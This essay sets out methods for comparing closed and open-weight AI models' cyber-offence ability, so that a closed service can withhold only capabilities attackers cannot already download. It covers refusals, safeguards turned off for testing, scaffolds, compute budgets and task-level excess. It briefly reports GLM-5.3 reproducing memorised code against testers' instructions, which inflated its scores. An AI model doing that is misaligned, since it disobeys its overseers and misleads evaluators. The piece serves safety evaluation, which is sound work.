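An evaluator who picked an open model by general ability could have chosen either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, but the choice matters a great deal on ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, at 78.0%. That is 45.8 points above Kimi K3 and 23.6 points above GLM-5.3. A safeguard based on the lead over Kimi K3 would withhold a good deal of capability that anyone could get by downloading GLM-5.3.

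Even "cyber" is too broad a category for a single baseline. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than Mythos 5's 83.8%, so Mythos 5, the closed model, had no measurable excess on that benchmark, but it had a large excess in exploit development. A safeguard that treated both kinds of task alike would be too strict on the tasks CyberGym tests or too loose on exploit development.

The lag, meaning the time an open model takes to match a level a closed model has already reached, also differs by domain. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag in general ability at four months in the first part of 2026. On the group's cyber index, it was six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The leading open model can differ too. Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability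 on 3 December, ahead of other recent open models, whereas Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first in cyber. CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*), but Kimi K3.1 Pro had not come out yet.

Testing every open model thoroughly would be expensive, so an evaluator can focus on those most likely to lead in the relevant domain. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI tested two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in cyber when it came out. An evaluator who doesn't know which models are likely to lead could run a short test in the domain on a dozen models, then test the best few at length.

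### How weak testing changes the measured difference

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. No test draws out everything. If C and O are the true scores of the closed and open models, and the test misses c points of the first and o points of the second, then:

measured excess = (C − c) − (O − o) = (C − O) + o − c

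If the open model isn't tested at full strength, the excess looks too large and the safeguard blocks too much. Under-testing the closed model makes the excess look too small, so the safeguard lets through abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere. The two errors cancel only if they are equal, and using the same settings for both models doesn't guarantee that.

Which error is more likely depends partly on who runs the test. The developer of a closed model has spent months learning how to get the best results from its own model, but may spend only a few days on a competitor's. An outside laboratory may have full control of the open model but have access to the closed one only through a service with safeguards turned on.

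### Refusals

A refusal counts as a failure in the score, so evaluators have to separate the tasks a model refused from the tasks it tried and failed.

Refusals have had little effect on open models' recent cyber scores. GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in the British institute's tests, mostly in reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). The testers ran those tasks again.

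The wording of a request can change whether a model refuses it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of a set of requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but never refused ten exploit-development tasks without that framing. A test whose tasks mention a criminal motive would therefore underestimate the model's capabilities. Refusals may matter more in biology, where GLM-5.2 declined some sensitive questions, though it answered them more often than the American models did.

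Refusals and classifiers can hide nearly all of a closed model's capability. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the closed models with system-level safeguards turned off. Government institutes can get such versions from developers, but most outside laboratories cannot. If these laboratories report a closed model's public score as its ability, they will underestimate how far it exceeds the best open models.

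Published tables don't always make clear which version of a system was tested. Z.ai's model card lists the 78.0% score on ExploitBench under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". With the fallback active, Fable 5 should have passed exploit work to Opus 4.8, which scored only 38.1% when CAISI tested it without its system-level safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the 78.0% to Mythos 5, which is probably correct. A reader who trusted the model card's label would conclude that Anthropic's public service gave customers the full ability.

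### Tools, scaffolding and prompts

A model on its own only produces text. To attack a test network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands it writes, returns the results and keeps it working on the task. The same model can score quite differently with different scaffolds.

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep. Models had to detect a common flaw in web applications that lets one user open another user's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own pipeline, built for this kind of work, scored between 53% and 61%. The purpose-built workflow probably accounts for much of that lead. In a contest run by another company, Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges and a Claude Opus model solved 35 inside Graphistry's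 own harness. Neither company's result isolates the difference between the models.

The usual remedy is to use one scaffold for every model, and CAISI mostly does this in its agent tests, with a standard, publicly available agent. This makes the comparison easy to reproduce, but a shared scaffold can suit one model better than another. Z.ai ran several of its cyber tests in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, so GLM-5.3 may have been at a small disadvantage in those tests. Attackers will use whatever scaffold works best with the model they have, so a safeguard should be based on each model's results with its best scaffold, with results from the shared scaffold reported as a check.

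Small details of the prompt also affect scores. For mathematics questions, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a prompt from Z.ai that only asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level in a fixed layout. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, a difference as large as many of the gaps that evaluators report between models.

### Computing budgets

Models that work as agents usually do better with more compute, up to a point. Evaluators limit compute by tokens, time, money or number of messages, and the unit they choose can favour one of the models being compared.

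Z.ai's ExploitGym results show how much a time limit can matter. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 869. The card attributes the last row to Fable 5, but for the reason given above, it probably describes Mythos 5.

| Model | Two hours | Six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 |
| Anthropic's model | 181 | 247 |

The closed model's lead over GLM-5.3 was 76 tasks with the short limit and 117 with the long one, so the short limit hid part of the excess even though all three models had the same time. Kimi K3 nearly doubled its score with the longer limit. One likely reason is that it generates text more slowly. Z.ai adjusted the times to a standard rate for each model, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In two hours of continuous generation, GLM-5.3 could produce about 830,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 290,000. An attacker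 could let a model run for a whole weekend, so a short time limit makes slow models look less dangerous than they are.

Token limits avoid the problem of speed but raise the question of which tokens to count. An agent re-reads its whole history at every step, which is cheap per token but adds up. CAISI's formula weights them differently:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

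An agent that wrote 100,000 tokens, read 300,000 distinct tokens and processed 10 million in total would use 369,000 weighted tokens. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens on some benchmarks and 500,000 on another.

An attacker's real constraint is perhaps closest to money, and open models compare better when spending is held equal. The British institute estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Seventy attempts with DeepSeek would cost about as much as one with Opus, a difference that a comparison with equal numbers of attempts does not capture.

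No token budget is right for every purpose, but an evaluator can check whether the conclusion depends on the budget. The British institute allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short cyber tasks. When it repeated the comparison on a larger set of tasks at 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones. If a larger budget changes the conclusion, the evaluator should keep raising it or report the excess at several budgets.

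### Faulty hosting

Whoever hosts an open model for testing can run it badly. They may use a heavily compressed copy, cut long inputs short or make a mistake in the software that formats requests. With any of these faults, the model still answers fluently, but a little worse than it should.

*How far behind are open models?* explains that this particularly affects careful testers, who often avoid the developer's own service to keep private test questions from leaking. They instead use other companies that promise to retain no data, and some of those companies' installations have subtle bugs. Testing several hosts and comparing the results helps, but it cannot rule out a small loss in performance.

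Faulty hosting also complicates the analysis's main finding, that open models are 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. The natural explanation for the difference is that developers have trained on public tests, or on very similar tasks, which raises their models' scores on those tests. But some of the difference may come from faulty hosting lowering open models' scores on the private benchmarks.

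CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 is a good example. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It chose a version that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test, to rule out configuration errors and check that the compression did little harm. This check takes little effort and would catch most serious faults. It may miss faults that appear only after hundreds of steps in the long tasks that matter most in cyber, so an evaluator should also reproduce at least one published result on an agent task.

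Reproducing a developer's score helps check that a model is installed correctly, but using that score in the comparison can mislead. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, placed its coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a private software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had written, and measured it well below the older Opus 4.6. Comparing self-reported scores for open models with independent scores for closed models can therefore hide the excess.

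### Answers a model remembers

Better elicitation raises scores towards a model's real ability, but some scores are already above it. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 open-source programs in which its testers had planted flaws. According to Pogorelec, the testers reviewed a sample of the successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory had contributed to about 80% of them. A model that remembers the original program can notice what has changed, but this is of little use against new or private software, which it has never read. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the testers forbade it.

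If this inflates only the open model's score, the safeguard will allow abilities that the open model lacks. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the net effect could be to overstate or understate the excess. Cutting off internet access does not solve the problem, because the knowledge is in the weights. Newly written or unpublished code would be a better test. The hypothetical laboratory that planted 100 flaws would need to use such code too.

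### Further training by a misuser

The methods described so far measure an open model as people download it. But people can also train the model further, and Casper and colleagues point out that this can add harmful capabilities. An evaluator has to decide how much of that potential to include in the baseline.

GLM-5.3 gives an idea of how much a model can improve through additional training alone. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2. About two months after GLM-5.2 came out, the ExploitBench score had risen from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the number of ExploitGym tasks solved in two hours from 29 to 105. Z.ai is a large company with a great many training environments, and a criminal group could not repeat this, but GLM-5.2's score in June was still a poor guide to what its weights could be trained to do.

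When a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, it makes sense to assume that someone capable and determined will try to misuse the model. OpenAI did so before publishing its gpt-oss models, when it tested how they would perform after deliberate tampering. The same assumption is not cautious for an excess-only safeguard, because a higher estimate of the open model's capability lets the closed service provide more. If nobody has actually done the training that the estimate assumes, the service would be giving attackers capabilities they do not yet have.

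The safer rule is to count further training only if someone has published the resulting model, or if the evaluator has done the training on a budget the assumed attacker could afford and measured the result. The evaluator should report the baselines before and after further training separately, since the first shows what anyone can get today and the second shows how quickly that could change and how soon to test again.

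### What an evaluator should publish

Another laboratory should be able to repeat the comparison and get about the same difference. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 provides almost enough information to do this, and most of the examples below come from it.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every system compared, which others the evaluator considered, and why it left them out | UK AISI chose likely leaders in cyber |
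| Versions | The exact checkpoint, number format and reasoning setting | 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, maximum thinking |
| Dates | Release of the weights, and dates of the tests | Weights released 16 June 2026 |
| Hosts | Who ran each model, and how the evaluator checked the installation | CAISI's own servers, two of Z.ai's scores reproduced |
| Budgets | Limits per attempt, number of attempts, and cost | One million weighted tokens on some tasks, 300 messages on ExploitBench |
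| Tools | Scaffold, permitted software, internet access and special prompts | Standard agent, with Z.ai's prompt for mathematics |
| Refusal handling | Which safeguards were on, how many tasks each model refused, and what the testers did next | System-level safeguards off for closed models, refusal training left in place for all |
| Training applied | Data, computing budget and results of any further training, or a statement that there was none | No versions with refusal training removed |

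The entry for versions should include a checksum of the weights, a short code calculated from the files that changes if the files change, because developers sometimes replace files under the same name. A closed model, whose weights can't be checked, can also change without notice. The best available substitute there is the developer's version label with the dates of testing.

An evaluator should also report the results for each task, which of these settings they varied, and how much the excess changed as a result. UK AISI, for instance, says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did no special tuning for them. The true excess may therefore be a little smaller than the measured one.

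## Putting two models on one scale

After testing a closed model and the baseline at full strength, an evaluator still has to measure the difference between the two sets of results. They can compare the scores, the dates when models reached the same score, estimates of underlying ability, or lists of the tasks each side solved. These comparisons often give different results for the same pair of models, and only the task lists identify what a safeguard should withhold.

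### The gap between two scores

The simplest measure subtracts the share of tasks the open model solves from the share the closed model solves:

score gap = closed model's score − open model's score

Anyone can check the gap between two models' scores, but the same gap can mean very different amounts of danger. Suppose an attack takes ten consecutive steps, and a model's score is its chance of completing each one. Going from 45% to 55% raises the chance of completing the whole attack from 0.03% to 0.25%, so the attack nearly always fails either way. Going from 85% to 95% raises it from 20% to 60%. Retrying failed steps would change these numbers, but a ten-point gap would still matter more at some scores than at others.

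The gap also depends on how the benchmark's designers chose its tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The two are equally difficult on Epoch's ability scale.

| Benchmark | Expected score at ability 140 | At ability 145 | At ability 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI | 25% | 48% | 72% |

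The same improvement in ability adds 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML's tasks probably cover a wider range of difficulty, so scores rise more gradually as models improve. Adding easy tasks to a benchmark also shrinks the gap between two models' scores, even though neither model has changed. If one model solves six of ten tasks and another solves five, the gap is ten percentage points. Adding ten tasks that both solve reduces the gap to five points.

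Gaps between models almost disappear on a saturated benchmark, where the best models already solve nearly everything that can be solved. The highest achievable score may be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives saturation as one reason people disagreed about Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, so the two models looked alike. Newer, harder benchmarks then showed a large difference in exploit development. A small gap on a saturated benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the excess is small.

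### The lag between two dates

Lag expresses the difference as time. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it by subtraction:

lag = D − T

Here D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. For example, OpenAI released the closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 crossed several of the score levels that o1-preview had crossed on various benchmarks, and the lag at those levels was 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

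Lag is easy to understand, and analysts can average it over benchmarks with different scoring systems. But a month of lag does not represent a fixed amount of capability. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, from March 2023, less than four points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. GPT-5, released about 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 20 points above it. A one-year lag would therefore have meant a small excess in the first period and a large one in the second.

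The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, has at least three such lags. It matched GPT-5.4 in yaroslavvb's analysis, which uses the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capability.

| Tests | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
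| CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

These lags don't measure how far ahead the best closed model was. As yaroslavvb points out, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index when it matched GPT-5.4, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

R1 matched o1-preview's performance in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview came out. That gap is the age of the closed performance that R1 had just matched. It is also how long open models took to match o1-preview, which nobody could have measured in September 2024. Similarly, we can't yet measure how long today's best closed model will keep its lead, and the time it has led so far is only a lower limit.

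A developer planning a safeguard would prefer the forward-looking figure, but it is easy to get wrong. If an analyst dates each lag by the closed model's release, recent lags look too short, because a lead's length is known only once an open model has caught up, and the recent leads that have already ended are the short ones. Dating each lag by the open model's release avoids this bias but answers only the backward-looking question.

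### What 17 benchmarks found about the lag

In *How far behind are open models?* (May 2026), Håvard Ihle, who runs WeirdML, and his team used the backward-looking method. They collected results from 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. A private benchmark's questions are not openly available, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

For most benchmarks, the team set thresholds five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they found the first closed model and the first open model to cross it, and counted the time between the two releases as one data point. If the same two models were first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the team counted the pair only once. This produced about 110 data points.

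Few benchmarks test every important model, so the first recorded model to cross a threshold may not have been the first capable of it. The team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have changed the lag much, and dropped the data point if so. They overruled some of its decisions, always to keep a data point it had rejected. The data set therefore depends on a fair number of judgement calls, although the team published the reasons for each.

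These data points gave the lags mentioned earlier of 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. On both, the lag had been shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

Yaroslavvb found a nearly opposite trend on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3, released less than a month before R1, and later fell to between two and three and a half months. Part of the difference may come from applying an index built around today's hard tests to old models. Even so, the trend is a weak basis for predicting when open models will catch up, because its direction depends on the choice of tests.

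The threshold method can also give a longer lag than comparing an open model with its closest closed match. Suppose closed models first reach 40% in January and 50% in June, and an open model reaches 50% in December, when no earlier open model has passed 35%. The open model is six months behind at 50%, but it is also the first open model to cross 40%, where the lag is 11 months. The study counts both lags because it measures how long closed models led at each threshold before an open model reached it. Kimi K2.5, for instance, has a lag of about ten months at one threshold on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI, although the team accepts that the model was not that far behind overall.

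### Why public benchmarks show a shorter lag

Ihle's team thinks developers of open models leave some benchmark questions in their training data, train their models towards the tests, or both. The newsletter Interconnects similarly presumes that leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American competitors do. But it calls the Chinese models "genuinely strong" and considers it naive to attribute their standing to overfitting.

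The study cannot prove this explanation because its public and private benchmarks also test different things. For example, all three of its reasoning benchmarks are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look much like an effect of privacy. Faulty hosting of open models could also explain some of the difference.

CAISI (2026) found a similar pattern when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own suite, which includes non-public tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it could not have picked tests after seeing where DeepSeek did badly.

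The pattern also appears within software engineering. Claude Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by five points on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, and by 16 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. The lead could be smaller on SWE-bench Verified partly because that benchmark is closer to saturation. Comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, partly corrects for this. Opus 4.6's odds were about 1.3 times DeepSeek's on the public benchmark and 1.9 times on the private one. The tasks still differ, since models fix reported problems in SWE-bench Verified and rewrite tools in another programming language in PortBench, but this is better evidence than a comparison across unrelated subjects.

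A developer that sets a ceiling from public scores will probably overestimate open models' abilities and restrict too little. Private tests are the better basis, provided the evaluator has checked how the open models are hosted.

However, the true difference between public and private lags may be smaller than the study suggests. According to the study's own audit, only six of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent evaluator that ran every model under comparable conditions. Several public benchmarks relied on scores reported by the models' developers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, every open model that was first to cross a threshold had a developer-reported score. If those scores were inflated, the public lag would look shorter than it is.

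Some private benchmarks may instead overstate how far open models lag behind closed ones. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. Testing a closed model on ARC-AGI requires sending the questions to its developer's service. Either kind of exposure could raise closed models' scores.

Ihle's team also suspects that open models are further behind on real work than on any of these benchmarks. Developers train on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and benchmark designers favour the same kind of task. The team calls this speculation, and the study has no data to test it.

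### The bias from counting the first model to cross

The date when a group of models first crosses a threshold depends partly on luck. Suppose five closed models each have a true score of 48%, and random variation gives each a 25% chance of measuring 50% or more. The probability that at least one measures 50% or more is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. If only one open model of the same ability takes the test, its chance is 25%. Closed models will therefore probably be recorded as reaching 50% before any of them has a true score that high.

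If the best closed models are improving by two points a month, this dates the start of the lag about a month too early. Luck can also make an open model cross the threshold early, which shortens the lag, but most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so luck probably overstates the lag overall. Ihle's team did not correct for this, but suggested that a more careful analysis could estimate the bias with the statistical model behind Epoch AI's index.

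### A scale for ability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a latent scale, meaning that it uses their test scores to estimate an ability that nobody can observe directly. The approach comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the model behind the index:

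expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Rearranging the formula gives the ability that a score s implies:

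C = D + (1/α) × ln(s / (1 − s))

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the easier one, which has a difficulty of 140, and scores 73%. Model Y takes only the harder one, which has a difficulty of 165, and scores 27%. The formula gives X an ability of about 150 and Y about 155, so Y is the more capable model despite its much lower score.

In practice, nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the abilities. This works only if enough models have taken several of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three or fewer. They then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that made this total as small as possible:

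sum of (expected score − observed score)² + a small penalty for extreme values

Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method. It starts by treating a very wide range of abilities and difficulties as possible, then calculates how plausible each combination is given the scores. Observed scores are modeled as scattering around the expected score in a beta distribution, a probability curve that stays between 0 and 1. Each benchmark has its own amount of scatter, which shrinks as the expected score nears 0 or 1. For each model, Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible abilities and a range that contains 90% of them. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so a model isn't rated higher just for being newer or larger.

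### Reading a difference on the latent scale

If Epoch AI added 50 to every ability and difficulty, all the expected scores would stay the same. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and for a similar reason it has no natural unit. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences have a meaning:

latent gap = closed model's ability − open model's ability

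A latent gap of g multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by e^(α × g). In the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight points between the best closed and best open models. If an open model scored 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a closed model eight points above it should score about 65% on WeirdML and 84% on ARC-AGI.

Both models' abilities should come from the same calculation, because new results shift the whole scale a little. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in Epoch AI's data from May and 161.7 in a later table. Comparing an old value for one model with a new value for another could make the gap between them look a couple of points too large or too small.

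An estimate is also less certain when it depends on very high or very low scores. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with two hypothetical results on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% would put a model's ability at 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. The essay's simplified model works less well near the extremes, so the second margin is rough.

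Evaluators can calculate lag from abilities instead of raw scores, which reduces the effect of one lucky result. They still need a rule for when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule gave the average lag of four months. Requiring the open model's main estimate to be higher would have given six months.

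The 5% rule counts many open models as having caught up when they are probably still behind. That may be reasonable for describing the state of the industry. But a ceiling should use the stricter rule, because declaring a match too early gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere.

CAISI builds its scale from results on individual tasks, while Epoch AI uses average scores on whole benchmarks. Each task has its own difficulty, all tasks share one slope, and a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put that model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves one time in ten.

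Ho and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of using whole benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves makes its questions count roughly twice as much in the index, even though the models' answers are the same. The researchers accepted this because many benchmarks publish only average scores.

### What a single number leaves out

A latent scale of this kind assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they found that a single number predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. The exceptions followed a pattern, with several Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which tests work with images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single ability with four, one of which covers work as an agent.

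Specialised models are the greatest danger for a safeguard. Epoch AI warns that these models can score low on the index and still be very capable in their own field. An open model trained mainly to write exploits could have a low overall score and still belong at the top of the cyber baseline.

A separate scale for each domain helps. CAISI calculates one for cyber, which is why GLM-5.2 matches a different closed model there. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. However, *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as its general one. The indices can therefore show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but not whether models are improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering.

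Even a scale for a single domain cannot show which tasks a model solved. Under CAISI's formula, the probability of a model's results on a set of tasks depends on its ability θ through this expression:

θ × (number of tasks solved) − sum of ln(1 + e^(θ − δ)) over all tasks

Each task has its own difficulty, δ. The formula's first term contains the number of solved tasks, and its second term is the same whichever tasks those were. Two models that solve 20 of 50 tasks therefore get the same ability, even if they solved none of the same tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* gives this property as one reason for the formula's special status in measurement. The property makes sense for ranking students, but a safeguard has to allow some tasks and block others, so it matters which tasks a model can solve.

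### Excess by task

The remaining measure starts from the lists of solved tasks:

excess by task = tasks the closed model solves − those that any baseline model also solves

Here the minus sign removes tasks from a list. Suppose a laboratory gives ten tasks to a closed model and a baseline.

| Tasks | Closed model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Solved | Not solved |
| 4, 5, 6 | Solved | Solved |
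| 7, 8 | Not solved | Solved |
| 9, 10 | Not solved | Not solved |

The closed model solves six tasks and the baseline solves five, so the score gap is one task. But the excess is three tasks, because the closed model solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 and the baseline does not. The two figures differ by the two tasks that only the baseline solves:

score gap, in tasks = excess by task − tasks only the baseline solves

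The excess is therefore always at least as large as the score gap against the same baseline. In the earlier example of 100 planted flaws, the closed model found 70 and the two open models together found 48, a gap of 22. The excess was 25, because the open models found three flaws that the closed model missed.

Total scores only set limits on the excess. If a closed model solves six of ten tasks and an open model solves five, the excess could be anything from one task to five. On CyberGym, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and the closed model Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 therefore failed on more than 230 of the benchmark's 1,507 flaws, and Claude Mythos 5 could have solved all of those tasks or none of them.

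A capability ceiling requires measuring the excess on each task, because a safeguard has to decide which requests to answer. In the ten-task example, the safeguard should withhold help with tasks 1, 2 and 3. A score gap of one task does not identify any of these, nor does a lag of four months or a latent gap of eight points.

The same applies when a developer sets the ceiling by sending risky requests to a weaker model. This fallback model may have the same ability score as the best open model but solve different tasks. If it solves tasks 1 to 5, its total equals the baseline's, but it does all three tasks that attackers could not get done elsewhere. It also fails tasks 6, 7 and 8, which anyone could complete with a downloaded model. A latent scale can help a developer shortlist fallback models, but the final choice should depend on which tasks each one solves.

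Measuring excess task by task is harder than the alternatives. Two runs of one model can succeed on different tasks by luck, so an evaluator has to repeat each task before counting a success as excess. The evaluator also needs every model's result on each task, which many benchmarks do not publish. ExploitBench is an exception, since Epoch AI could get results for each of its 41 software flaws.

The list also covers only the tasks in the test, but users will ask for help with others, so an evaluator has to look for what the excess tasks have in common. If all three in the example require the model to get past the same kind of browser protection, the developer can write a rule for that kind of work and test it on new cases. If they have nothing obvious in common, the evaluator needs more tasks before anyone can define what kinds of work the excess includes.

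## What cyber comparisons have found

Most published estimates put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber work, but the gap depends heavily on the task. In building exploits for known flaws, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to outside partners. Open models remain much further behind in long attacks on simulated networks. No test is good enough to show whether open models are behind in finding unknown flaws, or by how much.

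### The published lags

The table lists lag estimates from two government institutes and Epoch AI. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

| Tester | Open model | Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | A 32-step network attack | Nearly 7 months |
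| UK AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Four benchmarks on one scale | 4 months |
| CAISI, September (AsiaOne) | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's cyber tests | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | An index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |

For open models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured longer lags of 6 to 10 months in internal tests.

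The best-supported result is that GLM-5.2 matches Claude Opus 4.6, because the two institutes reached it with different tasks. The British result also makes it unlikely that CAISI's finding on this point reflects a bias towards showing an American lead. One might suspect such a bias because CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and presents its results as a comparison of American and Chinese models.

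CAISI and Epoch AI seem to disagree about GLM-5.3, possibly because they count back from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model scores about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates that estimate to 16 October, a week before they wrote. Counting back from October gives March or April, and Mythos Preview came out in April. CAISI's estimate of four months, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, also gives April. If Epoch AI counted from August too, its estimate gives January or February, and the two testers do disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has reached the level of Mythos Preview. Anyone who quotes a lag should therefore name the closed model that the open one matched.

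The research group Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months. The group measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in a human expert's working time, before the model usually fails. A model can finish longer tasks if it is allowed to use more tokens, so a lag measured at one token budget may not hold at another. The estimate is not fully independent of Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI's index includes Lyptus's results on two easy benchmarks.

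By contrast, one essay, *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, reports that GLM-5.1, an earlier open model from Z.ai, beat Opus 4.6 on a private test. Models had to rediscover and exploit real flaws that the essay's team had found, including one at a large American bank. Such a test is hard to train for, but it covers only the kinds of flaw that one team looks for. Opus 4.6 was also no longer the strongest closed model by then.

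### Short tasks and long attacks

UK AISI's 70 short tasks each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner, and eight require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. The match is least certain at the expert level, where each task accounts for 12.5 percentage points of a model's score.

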